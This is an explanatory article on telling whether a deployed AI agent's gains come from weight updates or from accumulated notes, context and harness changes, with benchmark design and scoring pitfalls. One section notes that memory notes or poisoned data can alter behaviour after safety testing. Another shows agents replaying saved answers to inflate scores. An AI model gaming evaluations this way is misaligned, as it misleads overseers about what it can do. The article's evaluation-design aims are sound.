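# Evaluating whether an AI agent's performance gains come from learning in deployment rather than from longer prompts

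## What can change when a deployed agent gets better

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending a message, then look at the result and act again. Companies increasingly leave one agent on the same job for weeks or months, and some of these agents improve. Researchers call the ability to keep improving after release "continual learning". It is hard to tell from an agent's scores whether it has this ability, because scores can rise when the model itself changes or when the model is given extra text about the agent's past work.

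An agent that answers employees' questions about a company's sales database might get 60 of every 100 questions right in its first month and 75 in its second. The instructions it receives with each question may have grown by a paragraph on which tables to trust. The agent may have filled a folder with notes on earlier mistakes. Its developer may have trained the model further on the first month's records, changing its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). Engineers may have rewritten the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages the text it receives and runs its loop of actions. The firm that hosts the model may have swapped in a newer version. Or the agent may not have changed at all, and the score may have risen because the hard questions came early or the employees learned to phrase their requests better.

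Experiments by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models came close to this case. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the work, describes an agent that queried a database to answer a series of questions. After each question, the agent received the correct answer and could write a note for later use. Each question started a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, often didn't open the folder at all. When the experimenters told it to read its notes first and then test its guesses about past errors, its score nearly doubled with no change to its weights. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, scored slightly higher than their predecessor Opus 5 even without notes. Anyone who saw only a deployed agent's monthly scores could mistake the effect of a new instruction or a newer model for learning.

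### How weights and context produce behaviour

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output forms an answer or a command. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. An agent's context consists of its instructions, the current task, the results of its commands so far, and any experience from earlier tasks (its past attempts, what it observed and the feedback it got).

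The usual shorthand, π_θ(action | context), means the probability that a model with weights θ takes a certain action in a given context. Here π is the policy, the agent's whole disposition to act. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* to point out that, for a model of fixed design, past experience can influence later behaviour only through the context or through θ.

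Suppose the company has moved its revenue figures to a new table. A newly installed agent assigns a low probability to querying that table because neither its training nor its instructions mention the move. A note about the move raises that probability without changing θ. Further training can also raise it, by replacing θ with new weights θ′ that favour the new table even without the note. The employee sees the same correct query in both cases. The other possible causes can be described in the same terms, though they involve neither notes nor further training. A new harness changes which contexts reach the model and which actions it can take, a new model version replaces θ entirely, and a change in the questions changes what the policy has to handle.

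### How experience gets back into the context

An agent works in a loop. The harness assembles a context, the model produces an action, and the harness carries it out and appends the result to the context. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. The context has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. When the window fills up, the harness drops older material or replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. The context disappears when the session ends, and the next session starts without it unless something outside the model has kept a record.

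That record is the memory store, a set of files or a database from which the harness or the agent puts experience back into the context. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) calls the store long-term memory and the context a small, transient working memory. The simplest method puts whole past attempts back into the context, with the feedback on each. More often the agent writes notes, which is risky because the model has to decide what is worth keeping before it knows what comes next (Anthropic, *The components of agent memory*, 2026).

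Text in the store has no effect until it reaches the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a directory of notes for each project, but only the first 200 lines of an index file load into every new session, according to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*. The agent has to open the rest itself. Retrieval can also fail. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six memory entries before seeing each task. The right rule reached the context on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the store contained it.

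So the size of a memory store is a poor guide to how much an agent has gained from it. In another of Anthropic's tests, which had Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red*, 机器之心 compared two models after about ten thousand steps. The early Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's marker of progress. The much newer Fable 5 had written nine files and won four badges. The models differ in far more than their notes, so the comparison can't show that writing fewer files caused the better play, but it does show that an agent can write many notes and still make little progress.

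The line between harness and context is partly a convention. LangChain's *Continual learning for AI agents* treats an agent's built-in system prompt as part of the harness, and the instructions and skills that configure the agent for a user as context. When explaining a performance gain, both count as context once the model receives them, but it still matters whether the text came from the agent's experience or from an engineer.

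### How text and training change behaviour

In-context learning is an improvement in behaviour caused by text in the context, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model shown three questions with correct queries will often write a fourth query in the same style. The improvement is available on the next task and disappears when the text is removed. Anthropic reserves the term for knowledge picked up within a single conversation and counts notes kept across sessions as memory, while Mirtaheri and colleagues also apply it to attempts replayed from earlier tasks. The broader usage suits questions of attribution because the text causes the improvement in both cases. Whether such a change counts as learning is disputed.

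Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples, each of which pairs a context with the output the model should have produced. Training adjusts the weights to make that output more probable in that context. For the database agent, the examples might be last month's questions paired with corrected queries. The correct outputs can come from a person, a stronger model, or the agent's own successful attempts.

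Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then makes the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, places GRPO at the start of the recipe behind DeepSeek R1, the January 2025 model that opened what he calls the RL era. Mirtaheri and colleagues apply the same method after deployment, with 16 attempts per round. Because the model learns only from differences in score within the group, it learns nothing from a round in which all 16 attempts score the same.

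Self-distillation trains a model to imitate how it behaves when given more information, whereas ordinary distillation trains it to imitate a different model. In SDPO, the variant that Mirtaheri and colleagues test, the teacher starts as a copy of the model and also sees either a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the grader's feedback on the failed one. Training then moves the original model's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This puts an improvement that first depended on extra text into the weights, so an evaluator who finds no notes in the context cannot rule out that notes contributed to it.

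LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a compact way to store a weight change. The trainer keeps the model's billions of original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, whose effect is added to theirs. Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and self-distillation can all train an adapter. Engineers can keep it as a separate file and unload it to get the original model back. An adapter trained on deployment experience still counts as a weight update, because it changes θ in the policy even though the original weights stay the same.

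### Why the source of a gain matters

The first thing that can change is the cost of running the agent. If it keeps its experience as text, the model has to process that text on every task where it is in the context. Weight updates take up no room in the context, but the training is expensive. In practice, either approach can be cheaper. Anthropic had Claude build a wiki, a set of linked summary pages, over a large archive of company documents. According to 机器之心, the agent met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and a search tool, against 53% with search alone, and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by the startup Engram, puts the cost of training a model to use a fixed set of notes at roughly 5 to 30% of the cost of building a good text memory, though Engram has an interest in such training.

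Old and new experience stored as text also compete for space in the same context window, and Dorovatas and colleagues point out that models perform worse as their contexts grow longer. A memory store can hold far more than the window, but it either grows without limit or has to compress its contents and risk losing something important. An agent that improved through notes in its second month may therefore level off in its sixth for reasons that would not affect an agent with updated weights.

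How long a gain lasts depends on its source too. Notes are plain text, so the company can give them to a different model when the current one is retired, whereas an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. But notes go stale. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Gains from training can outlast such changes if the model learned something general. Engram's trained model still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned how to use notes more than the contents of any particular page.

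Written notes are also easier to delete or correct than what an agent has learned in its weights. If a customer withdraws consent for the use of certain records, or a note turns out to be wrong, someone can find the text and remove it. In Anthropic's product for hosted agents, according to i-SCOOP, permanently deleting a memory store removes every memory in it and all earlier versions. In the *Pokémon* experiment, Claude had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain, and with that note it went back to an earlier road three times and never reached the next city. It got there after an offline pass checked the notes against the session records and corrected the error. Weights contain no such line to correct. A developer can unload an adapter or return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), but that also discards the good lessons from the same period. Gradient Flow's *Why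 do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes revisions to memory and instructions as comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. It calls routine weight updates a problem of trust, with privacy, poisoned data and rollback among the open questions.

Weight updates can also damage abilities they were not meant to change. A method may even lower success on the tasks it trains on. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that SDPO on its own raised success on one set of software repairs from 13.4% to 16.8% but cut it from 57.7% to 44.8% on tasks in a simulated suite of apps. Retained text also has side effects. On database repairs, agents with past attempts in their context increasingly submitted an answer without first running an exploratory query.

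The source of a gain also matters for safety testing. Before release, a developer tests a model with particular weights and a particular range of contexts. Once the weights change, those results no longer describe the system in use, and the developer has to repeat the tests on the new checkpoint. A gain through context leaves the tested weights in place, which is somewhat reassuring, though probably less than it sounds, because the original tests did not include two months of accumulated notes, and a bad note can affect behaviour just as a good one can. The sensible response in this case is to test the agent with its notes loaded and to control what enters the store.

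### What deployed agents use in late 2026

Most deployed agents that improve with use do so through text. Engram, whose research concerns training, calls text memory the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) similarly starts from the premise that today's frontier models are frozen at deployment and that any apparent adaptation comes from prompting, retrieval, memory or external tools. These are practitioners' judgements, and nobody has published a count of deployed systems, but current products are consistent with them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets customers keep an agent's notes on their own infrastructure and use them across runs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a hosted equivalent in public beta and quotes a customer who credits memory across sessions with speeding up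 document verification by 30%.

The best-known exception is the coding tool Cursor. Its makers use reinforcement learning to train Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on users' interactions with it, and they say this can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. This updates the model's weights from live use, but it differs from the case of the database agent because the training pools many users' interactions. Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, observes of Cursor's earlier code-completion model that such training improves the model for everyone but does not let an individual agent learn from its own experience. If a company's agent ran on such a model, its answers could improve in the second month because of corrections that other companies' employees made.

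## Deciding what would count as learning

Common definitions of learning disagree about whether an agent that improves by reading its own notes has learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) test whether agents improve with experience and accept any mechanism that produces the improvement. Part of the disagreement comes from conflating where a change is stored, inside or outside the weights, with whether it lasts for later tasks or disappears with the current input.

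### Where a change sits and how long it stays

A saved memory file persists, but it sits outside the model's weights. The sales-database agent's note about the moved revenue table will still be there next month, but the model that reads it will have the same weights as when the company installed it.

Test-time training, a family of methods that adjust a model's weights while it works on an input, can do the reverse. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply the idea to long documents. Their method, In-Place TTT, cuts a document into chunks of, for example, 1,024 tokens. The model processes one chunk with its current weights. The software then changes one matrix W in some of the model's layers by a single training step:

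W_new = W_old − η∇L

Here L is a loss that falls as the matrix gets better at predicting upcoming tokens, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The model reads the next chunk with the new matrix, so earlier chunks influence how it handles later ones. On a benchmark of long texts, a four-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% with the method and 74.3% without it at 64,000 tokens, after the same preparatory training. The method works by changing weights, but the software restores the original matrix at the end of each document, so the changes don't carry over to the next one.

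A weight change can also persist across tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues keep a single LoRA adapter and its optimizer state throughout a sequence of tasks.

| | Gone when the input or session ends | Still there for later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the weights** | Worked examples in the current conversation | A saved memory file |
| **In the weights** | In-Place TTT, with its reset after each document | The adapter that Mirtaheri and colleagues train across tasks |

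Most definitions of learning select part of this table. Defining learning as updating weights selects the bottom row. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, comes closer to selecting the right-hand column. It counts changes to memories, skill libraries and interaction rules outside the model as continual learning. It distinguishes these from search and repeated sampling, which can improve one answer but usually leave the system unchanged. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) requires both properties. Under its definition, an agent has internalized something only if its experience durably changes its "adaptive state", meaning its weights, adapters or another learned policy.

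### Mechanisms on the border

Some methods are hard to place in the table. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that attends directly to only the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it trains to predict the text, updating the weights of some layers in the last quarter of the network once every 1,000 tokens. Older text can affect its predictions only through those updated weights. The method is "end-to-end" because training before release optimizes the starting weights for the model's performance after these updates.

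This does update the weights, but each new text starts again from the same initial weights. Tandon and colleagues point out that the model can be viewed as a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token. In this case, the changed weights are the summary, so the method as tested belongs with In-Place TTT. If an operator saved the weights at the end of a text, the method would move to the durable column with no change to its mechanism, so durability depends partly on how the operator runs the system. In earlier work on a robot's video stream, which Tandon and colleagues cite, not resetting the weights led to a much larger improvement.

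In the same experiments, testing only for exact recall would have missed what the model retained and suggested that the weight updates did almost nothing. The self-training model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model that could consult its entire context, but it found a random identifier planted in a text of 128,000 tokens only 3% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary model.

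Cartridges are harder to classify. When a model reads text, it stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. These vectors make up the KV cache, the form the context takes inside a running model. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses training to produce a much smaller cache. The model first generates and answers questions about a collection of documents. Training then adjusts the vectors in the small cache until the model, with that cache loaded, gives the same token probabilities as it would with the documents in its context. The model's weights stay frozen. The finished Cartridge is loaded in front of a user's question, as a document would be, and it matched the performance of the full text with 38.6 times less memory.

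A Cartridge is durable, but it is neither text nor part of the original model, and papers classify it differently. Eyuboglu and colleagues call it an adapter, while Dorovatas and colleagues list such trained vectors as external memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight methods, puts Cartridges under external state in a diagram and under sparse weight changes in a table. The training recipe doesn't settle the classification, because Eyuboglu and colleagues also used it to train a LoRA version, which did worse. It makes sense to report a Cartridge as a separate trained component and to test the agent with it unloaded, because an evaluator who only checked the context for notes and the base model for changes would miss it.

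A trained retrieval policy is similarly hard to classify. *MemRL* (2026) describes an agent that has a frozen language model and stores each experience with an estimate of its usefulness. Feedback on the agent's work updates the estimates, which then guide what the agent retrieves. The paper calls this approach non-parametric, and Mirtaheri and colleagues also class learned selection of experience as adaptation through context. Xu and colleagues instead count the retrieval policy as a learning channel if experience updates it and it persists. These views are compatible once the component is specified, because the language model has not changed but the agent as a whole contains something that feedback has trained. Resetting the usefulness estimates while keeping the stored experiences would show how much the training contributed.

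*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) shows mathematically that running a model with a context is equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to some of its weights. Text in the context therefore acts somewhat like a temporary adapter. This makes the two rows harder to separate, since it is harder to argue that reading and training differ deeply in kind. The equivalence has less bearing on attribution, because the weights on disk stay the same and the effect ends when somebody deletes the text.

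### Five claims and the comparison each one needs

Evaluators can test an agent without first agreeing on a definition of learning. "The agent has learned from its work" can mean at least five things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own comparison.

1. **The agent does better with its experience than without it.** The comparison is with the same agent on the same tasks with nothing carried over. Asawa and colleagues define the gain on task t as g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless), the reward with accumulated state minus the reward without it. A hard task lowers both terms, so its difficulty largely cancels out.
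2. **The content of the experience matters, and not only its length.** The evaluator replaces the experience with an equal amount of text about unrelated work. For a weight update, the counterpart is an equal amount of training on unrelated records.
3. **The improvement remains without the context.** The evaluator withholds the retained experience from the adapted agent and compares it with an agent that never adapted, also without notes.
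4. **The improvement reaches tasks the agent has not seen.** Both the adapted and the original agent attempt tasks that played no part in the adaptation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this as forward transfer: accuracy on a stage of tasks just before the agent trains on it, minus the original model's accuracy on that stage.
5. **The improvement lasts.** The evaluator repeats the earlier tests after the agent has gone on to other work. The corresponding measure is backward transfer, which is accuracy on an earlier stage at the end of the sequence minus accuracy just after training on that stage. A negative value means that the agent has forgotten.

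Take the sales-database agent whose score rose from 60 correct answers in 100 to 75. A copy that carries nothing over answers 66 of the second month's questions, so the gain is 9 points and the other 6 have some other cause, perhaps easier questions. Given equally long notes about an unrelated database, the copy answers 68. About 7 points of the gain then seem to come from what the notes contain. If the agent falls back to 66 when the evaluator takes its notes away, the first two claims hold and the third fails. (Differences this small could also be chance.)

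The claims are only roughly ordered, because an agent can satisfy a later one without satisfying an earlier one. An agent that keeps reading a note saying that revenue excludes refunds could use it to answer new questions for years, and would satisfy every claim except the one about removing the context. An agent whose developer trained it on last month's corrected queries might reproduce those queries without notes and still fail on new ones. Reporting only that an agent "learned" hides these differences.

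An improvement can also be lost even when whatever stores it persists. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes an experiment in which agents worked through tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the system prompt based on past attempts, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%. After the biology stage, accuracy on those questions had fallen almost to its starting level. The agent had carried a prompt forward throughout, but later rewrites had displaced what was useful in it.

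Some studies already report several of these claims separately. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) measures an assistant's gain during deployment and, separately, its performance on held-out tasks afterward. It also averages scores on seven tests of general ability, run without any harness, to check whether improving at the job made the assistant worse at other things.

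### Whether an agent with notes has learned

Most of the disagreement is about the third claim. Xu and colleagues classify every way of improving an agent by whether it changes the weights θ or the context. An agent that keeps its experience only in external memory starts every session with its original weights (θ_t = θ_0 after any number t of sessions), even if it accumulates thousands of notes and its scores rise.

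They call this the frozen novice problem. A person who has written a lesson in a diary but not absorbed it has to consult the diary whenever they need it. They also draw on research in which physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. On this view, expertise is a reorganization of knowledge that a longer list of examples does not produce. They use the phrase "treating a memo as a mind" to criticize describing the growth of an agent's files as learning.

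They object to how the products are described, not to the products themselves. They say external memory was the right choice to ship because people can inspect and reverse it, and they accept that an agent with it may improve substantially. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes the same distinction because it matters for safety testing.

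Some evaluators are neutral about mechanism because they judge an agent by what its user gets, and an employee who asks for a sales figure gets the same correct answer from a good note as from a good adapter. Asawa and colleagues therefore test the whole system, although every system they report on stores its experience as text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* allows an update to change weights, edit a prompt, write to external memory, attach an adapter or do nothing. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the position in their title, *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*. In *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer is "fairly confident" that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes, but admits to not having reviewed the literature thoroughly. A commenter on another LessWrong post,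 *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a system continues to learn if it can acquire new knowledge and skills by any means, and that anyone who wants a narrower definition should justify it.

The best reply to Xu and colleagues is that a frozen model can apply a rule supplied in its context. One database in *Continual Learning Bench* stores the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. An agent that has written this down can use it to answer questions about products it has never come across, so comparing the agent to someone looking up old cases understates what it can do. Xu and colleagues concede that written rules and programs can generalize perfectly from within the context, and that models can sometimes work out a new rule from examples alone.

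Xu and colleagues don't concede that the agent has the ability once the note is gone. The distinction has practical consequences because a stored note can fail to reach the context. But changing the weights doesn't guarantee the ability either. Later training can overwrite a lesson, and Xu and colleagues themselves cite studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed how a model reaches knowledge it already had. So θ_t = θ_0 shows that the model has internalized nothing, but a change in θ doesn't show that it has internalized the lesson in question.

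Dorovatas and colleagues count both in-context and in-weight changes as learning. They assign fast adaptation to context and slow, general improvement to occasional weight updates. In their view, a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or in what users need, however good its memory.

The two camps agree that good notes can improve a frozen agent's work without changing its weights. Whether notes can do everything that training could have done is an empirical question, and it matters more than whether to call the improvement "learning".

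### When stored examples are not enough

Xu and colleagues offer a theorem on this question for tasks that combine known concepts in pairs. Suppose an agent has to say how any two of k drugs interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent has seen the correct answer for n of them. One version of the agent stores those n answers and retrieves them for a frozen model, while another trains on them.

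The theorem assumes that the storing agent always gets a stored pair right. For any other pair, the frozen model studies the examples it retrieves and reasons as well as it can, but its accuracy never exceeds some ceiling ᾱ below 1. This is the assumption of bounded in-context accuracy. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

The first term covers the stored pairs and the second covers the rest. If the target accuracy is T, and T is above ᾱ, rearranging gives the number of pairs the agent must store:

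n ≥ N(T − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

With 20 drugs there are 190 pairs. If in-context accuracy is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the agent needs to store at least 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the pairs, which is 143 when rounded up. With 40 drugs there are 780 pairs, and the agent needs to store at least 585. The requirement grows with the square of the number of concepts because the agent has to store a fixed share of all the pairs.

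The result is very sensitive to the in-context accuracy ᾱ. At 0.8, the agent with 20 drugs needs 95 stored pairs. At 0.9, the model reaches the target on pairs it has never seen, so the numerator and the bound are both zero. Xu and colleagues say that the theorem implies nothing in that case.

The other half of the theorem concerns the agent that trains. If the true rule belongs to a known family of rules, the number of examples a suitable learner needs depends on how complex that family is, not on the number of concepts. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "multiply the two numbers, add a secret constant c and keep the remainder after dividing by 101". If 12 and 15 give 86, then c must be 7, because 12 × 15 + 7 = 187, which leaves a remainder of 86. After this one example, the learner can answer every pair.

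This example also exposes a weakness in the comparison. The learner succeeds quickly because it knows the form of the rule in advance and only has to find c. An agent with frozen weights could do the same subtraction, directly or with a few lines of code, if its context included the form of the rule. Xu and colleagues assume that frozen language models do badly at such arithmetic when the divisor is large. Whether this holds depends on the model and its tools, and it seems doubtful for an agent that can run programs.

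The theorem also does not show that fine-tuning a real language model produces a suitable learner. Its guarantee comes from a general result in learning theory that enough examples suffice for an appropriate learner. Adjusting billions of weights on a few dozen records may miss the rule, memorize the records or damage other abilities. The theorem has little bearing on tasks with no underlying rule. If the answers for different pairs were unrelated, both the frozen model and a trained one could only guess at unseen pairs. Training has an advantage only when there is a rule that the trained model learns and the frozen model, with the examples in its prompt, does not.

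The bound assumes that retrieval of a stored pair never fails, so real agents might need more than 143 pairs. But the bound may also overestimate the number needed, because the ceiling ᾱ has to hold however many examples the model sees. A ceiling measured with five examples in the context could be well below what the same model would achieve with a hundred, or with a good written summary of them.

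It is unclear how often the assumption holds in practice, and existing comparisons have produced conflicting results. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which agents that stored their reflections in weights beat agents that stored them externally, by a larger margin on new types of question. They cite another in which fine-tuning and in-context learning generalized about equally well when the model and data were the same. Mirtaheri and colleagues list similarly mixed results: prompt optimization has outperformed reinforcement learning on fixed training data, while weight updates won an online comparison on an adversarial instruction-following task.

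Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run an experiment on a frontier model with computation held equal. They say their claim about performance in a given domain would be refuted if a system with fixed weights consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. They propose testing for this with four versions of the same agent.

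## Building a task sequence and comparing the agent with a copy that keeps nothing

Comparing versions of an agent can reveal learning only if the tasks give the agent something to learn. If the sales-database agent answered forty unrelated trivia questions, a perfect memory of the earlier ones would not help it with the last, and an evaluator might conclude that the memory didn't work. The task stream, the ordered sequence of tasks the agent is given, therefore needs as much care as the comparison.

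### What the tasks need to have in common

Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for the task streams in *Continual Learning Bench*. First, the agent has to start well below the best possible score, and more training before release should not be able to close the gap. Otherwise, a stronger model would look the same as one that learns during deployment. Second, the tasks have to share hidden structure that the agent can discover and use, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. Third, earlier tasks have to provide evidence about that structure through error messages, failed tests or scores.

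In their database stream, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, covering office products, electronics and musical instruments. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names. For example, reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, and a column called vrf records whether a purchase was verified. A query that works for one product group can also fail for another, because electronics has no table of product attributes and musical instruments have no table of categories.

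The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer scores

r = 1 − (queries used)/15

and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that already knows about g2_reviews and vrf can count the verified purchases of electronics with one query, which scores 0.93. An agent that first spends three queries finding the table and the column scores 0.73.

After question 20 the database changes, as it might after a company migrates to a new system. Electronics gets a second price column with updated prices, while the old column stays. An agent that relies on its notes can keep querying the old column and get outdated prices without any error message. The table of attributes for musical instruments loses some rows, its name gets the suffix "_legacy", and a new table replaces it. Other parts of the database stay the same, so the agent has to work out which of its notes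 still hold.

Another stream in the benchmark meets the first condition unusually well. The agent receives 90 radio scans, one at a time, and after each one reports which channels transmitters use, including transmitters that are silent during the scan. A single scan contains no trace of a silent transmitter, so a stronger model has no advantage without a memory. All twelve systems scored about 19.8 out of 90 when they kept nothing (each system's total score minus its gain). With memory, they scored between 19.8 and 46.2. In a stream of software bugs, by contrast, scores without memory ranged from 5.9 to 10.0 out of 19, because models learn to fix bugs before release.

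A designer can check these conditions before running the full experiment. Asawa and colleagues had two or three experts in the field review each stream. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) includes a task only if an agent passes fewer than five of ten attempts without help but can solve it with human-written instructions. The second requirement excludes impossible tasks, where a low score would wrongly suggest room for improvement.

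Expert review doesn't always settle whether an agent could have learned. In one stream of *Continual Learning Bench*, the agent estimates survival rates for a fictional disease from a series of biased studies. Experts judged the hidden structure learnable, but no system made much use of it. The agent gets no scores between reports, so it has to find its mistakes by comparing the studies. A gain near zero could mean that the agents learn badly or that the evidence is too weak. Human scores would help show which, and Asawa and colleagues report work on collecting them for some streams.

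### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

In test-then-train scoring, each task in a stream serves first as a test and then as training material. The agent attempts the task with only what it kept from earlier ones, and the evaluator records the score before the agent gets feedback and updates its notes or weights. The statistician Philip Dawid set out the underlying idea in 1984 and called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". He proposed judging a forecasting system by how well it predicts each observation from the ones before it.

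*StreamBench* brought this kind of evaluation to language-model agents, scoring them over a sequence of inputs and feedback. In *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes reusable instructions, called "skills", after it sees the feedback on a task, and can use them from the next task onward. An agent that updates its weights needs the same rule. If it trains once every ten tasks, all ten scores must come from the weights it had before that round of training.

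Test-then-train scoring doesn't stop an agent from replaying old answers. Suppose the evaluator asks for the number of verified electronics purchases at question 8 and again at question 15. An agent that saved the first answer can repeat it without a query and score 1.0, while an agent that learned the schema but didn't save the answer has to run one query and scores 0.93. Near-duplicate questions cause a milder version of the problem, since the agent may only need to change one word in a saved query. Reusing saved work is a real benefit of memory, but it is poor evidence that the agent has learned how the database works. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires gains to transfer beyond remembered episodes before they count as continual learning.

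The usual remedy is to vary the tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) give agents a series of machine-learning problems and change the target, dataset or sampling from one to the next, so that an agent can't resubmit its last solution. They also give public datasets neutral names, because an agent that recognizes a dataset may already know a good solution. One series consists of equations that become simpler after a change of variables. It includes an equation without the expected symmetry, to test whether agents check that the change of variables applies.

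If the tasks vary too much, they may no longer share the structure that made learning possible. To check whether they vary too little, an evaluator can run a simple program that finds the most similar earlier task and returns its answer. If the program scores nearly as well as the agent, the task sequence mostly tests recall.

### Gain and what normalizing it does

An agent's scores over time can be misleading even in a well-built stream. Guan and colleagues order their tasks roughly from easy to hard, so an agent could learn a lot while its scores fall. The gain defined earlier removes most of this problem because it subtracts the score of a stateless baseline, the copy that keeps nothing. If the agent counts the verified purchases with one query and scores 0.93, while the baseline needs four and scores 0.73, the gain on that question is 0.20. The evaluator then adds up or averages the gains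 across the stream.

The two runs should use the same harness as well as the same model. On the software bugs in *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 without memory scored 7.1 in a plain harness and 5.9 in Claude Code, so a comparison across harnesses would have mixed the effect of the harness with the effect of experience. The evaluator also has to decide what to reset in the environment. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's conversation and files persist across software tasks but restores the code to the right starting version for each task. In its phone-assistant tasks, the contacts, messages and calendar also persist, including any errors the agent has made in them. Part of the difference between the two runs can then come from a damaged calendar rather than from what the agent remembers.

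Streams use different scales, such as profit in one and accuracy in another. To combine them, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room that the stateless agent had for improvement:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

All three terms are average scores over the stream. An agent that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1 has a normalized gain of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. One that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 has a normalized gain of 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. The second agent improved by fewer points but closed a larger share of the gap to the maximum.

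That ranking makes sense if the last errors are the hardest to remove. But the formula also magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. With a baseline of 0.95, a rise of 0.01, which could easily be luck, counts as a normalized gain of 0.20. The formula magnifies losses too. A drop from 0.80 to 0.70 gives −0.50, while a drop from 0.40 to 0.30 gives only −0.17.

This affected the benchmark's published averages. GPT-5.4 with a notepad has an average normalized gain of 7.8% across six streams. Calculated per stream from the published totals, its gain is −48% on the survival studies, where the notes made its estimates worse and the maximum was not far above its baseline, and averages 19% on the other five. A reader who saw only the 7.8% might think the system learned little on any stream.

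The maximum also depends partly on the designers' judgement. In the database stream it is 1.0, which an agent can reach only by answering all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries. Even an agent that knows the schema perfectly usually needs one query to look up a number, so a perfect learner would score somewhat below the maximum. For poker, the designers set the maximum by simulating an expert who knew each opponent's strategy. A normalized gain of 25% therefore means the agent covered a quarter of the distance to a chosen reference point, which may be less or more than a quarter of what it could have learned.

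A low baseline can also make a system look better than it is. On the survival studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest final score, because it had done so badly without its earlier notes that even a large improvement left it last. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward alongside gain, and an evaluator choosing an agent for a job should look at both.

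### What Continual Learning Bench found

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains: database queries, software bugs, radio monitoring, survival studies, poker and sales forecasting. The twelve systems combine five models with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest, called plain context in the table below, keeps the whole history in the context until it no longer fits. Another gives the model a notepad so it can rewrite its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code and its OpenAI counterpart, Codex, keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows.

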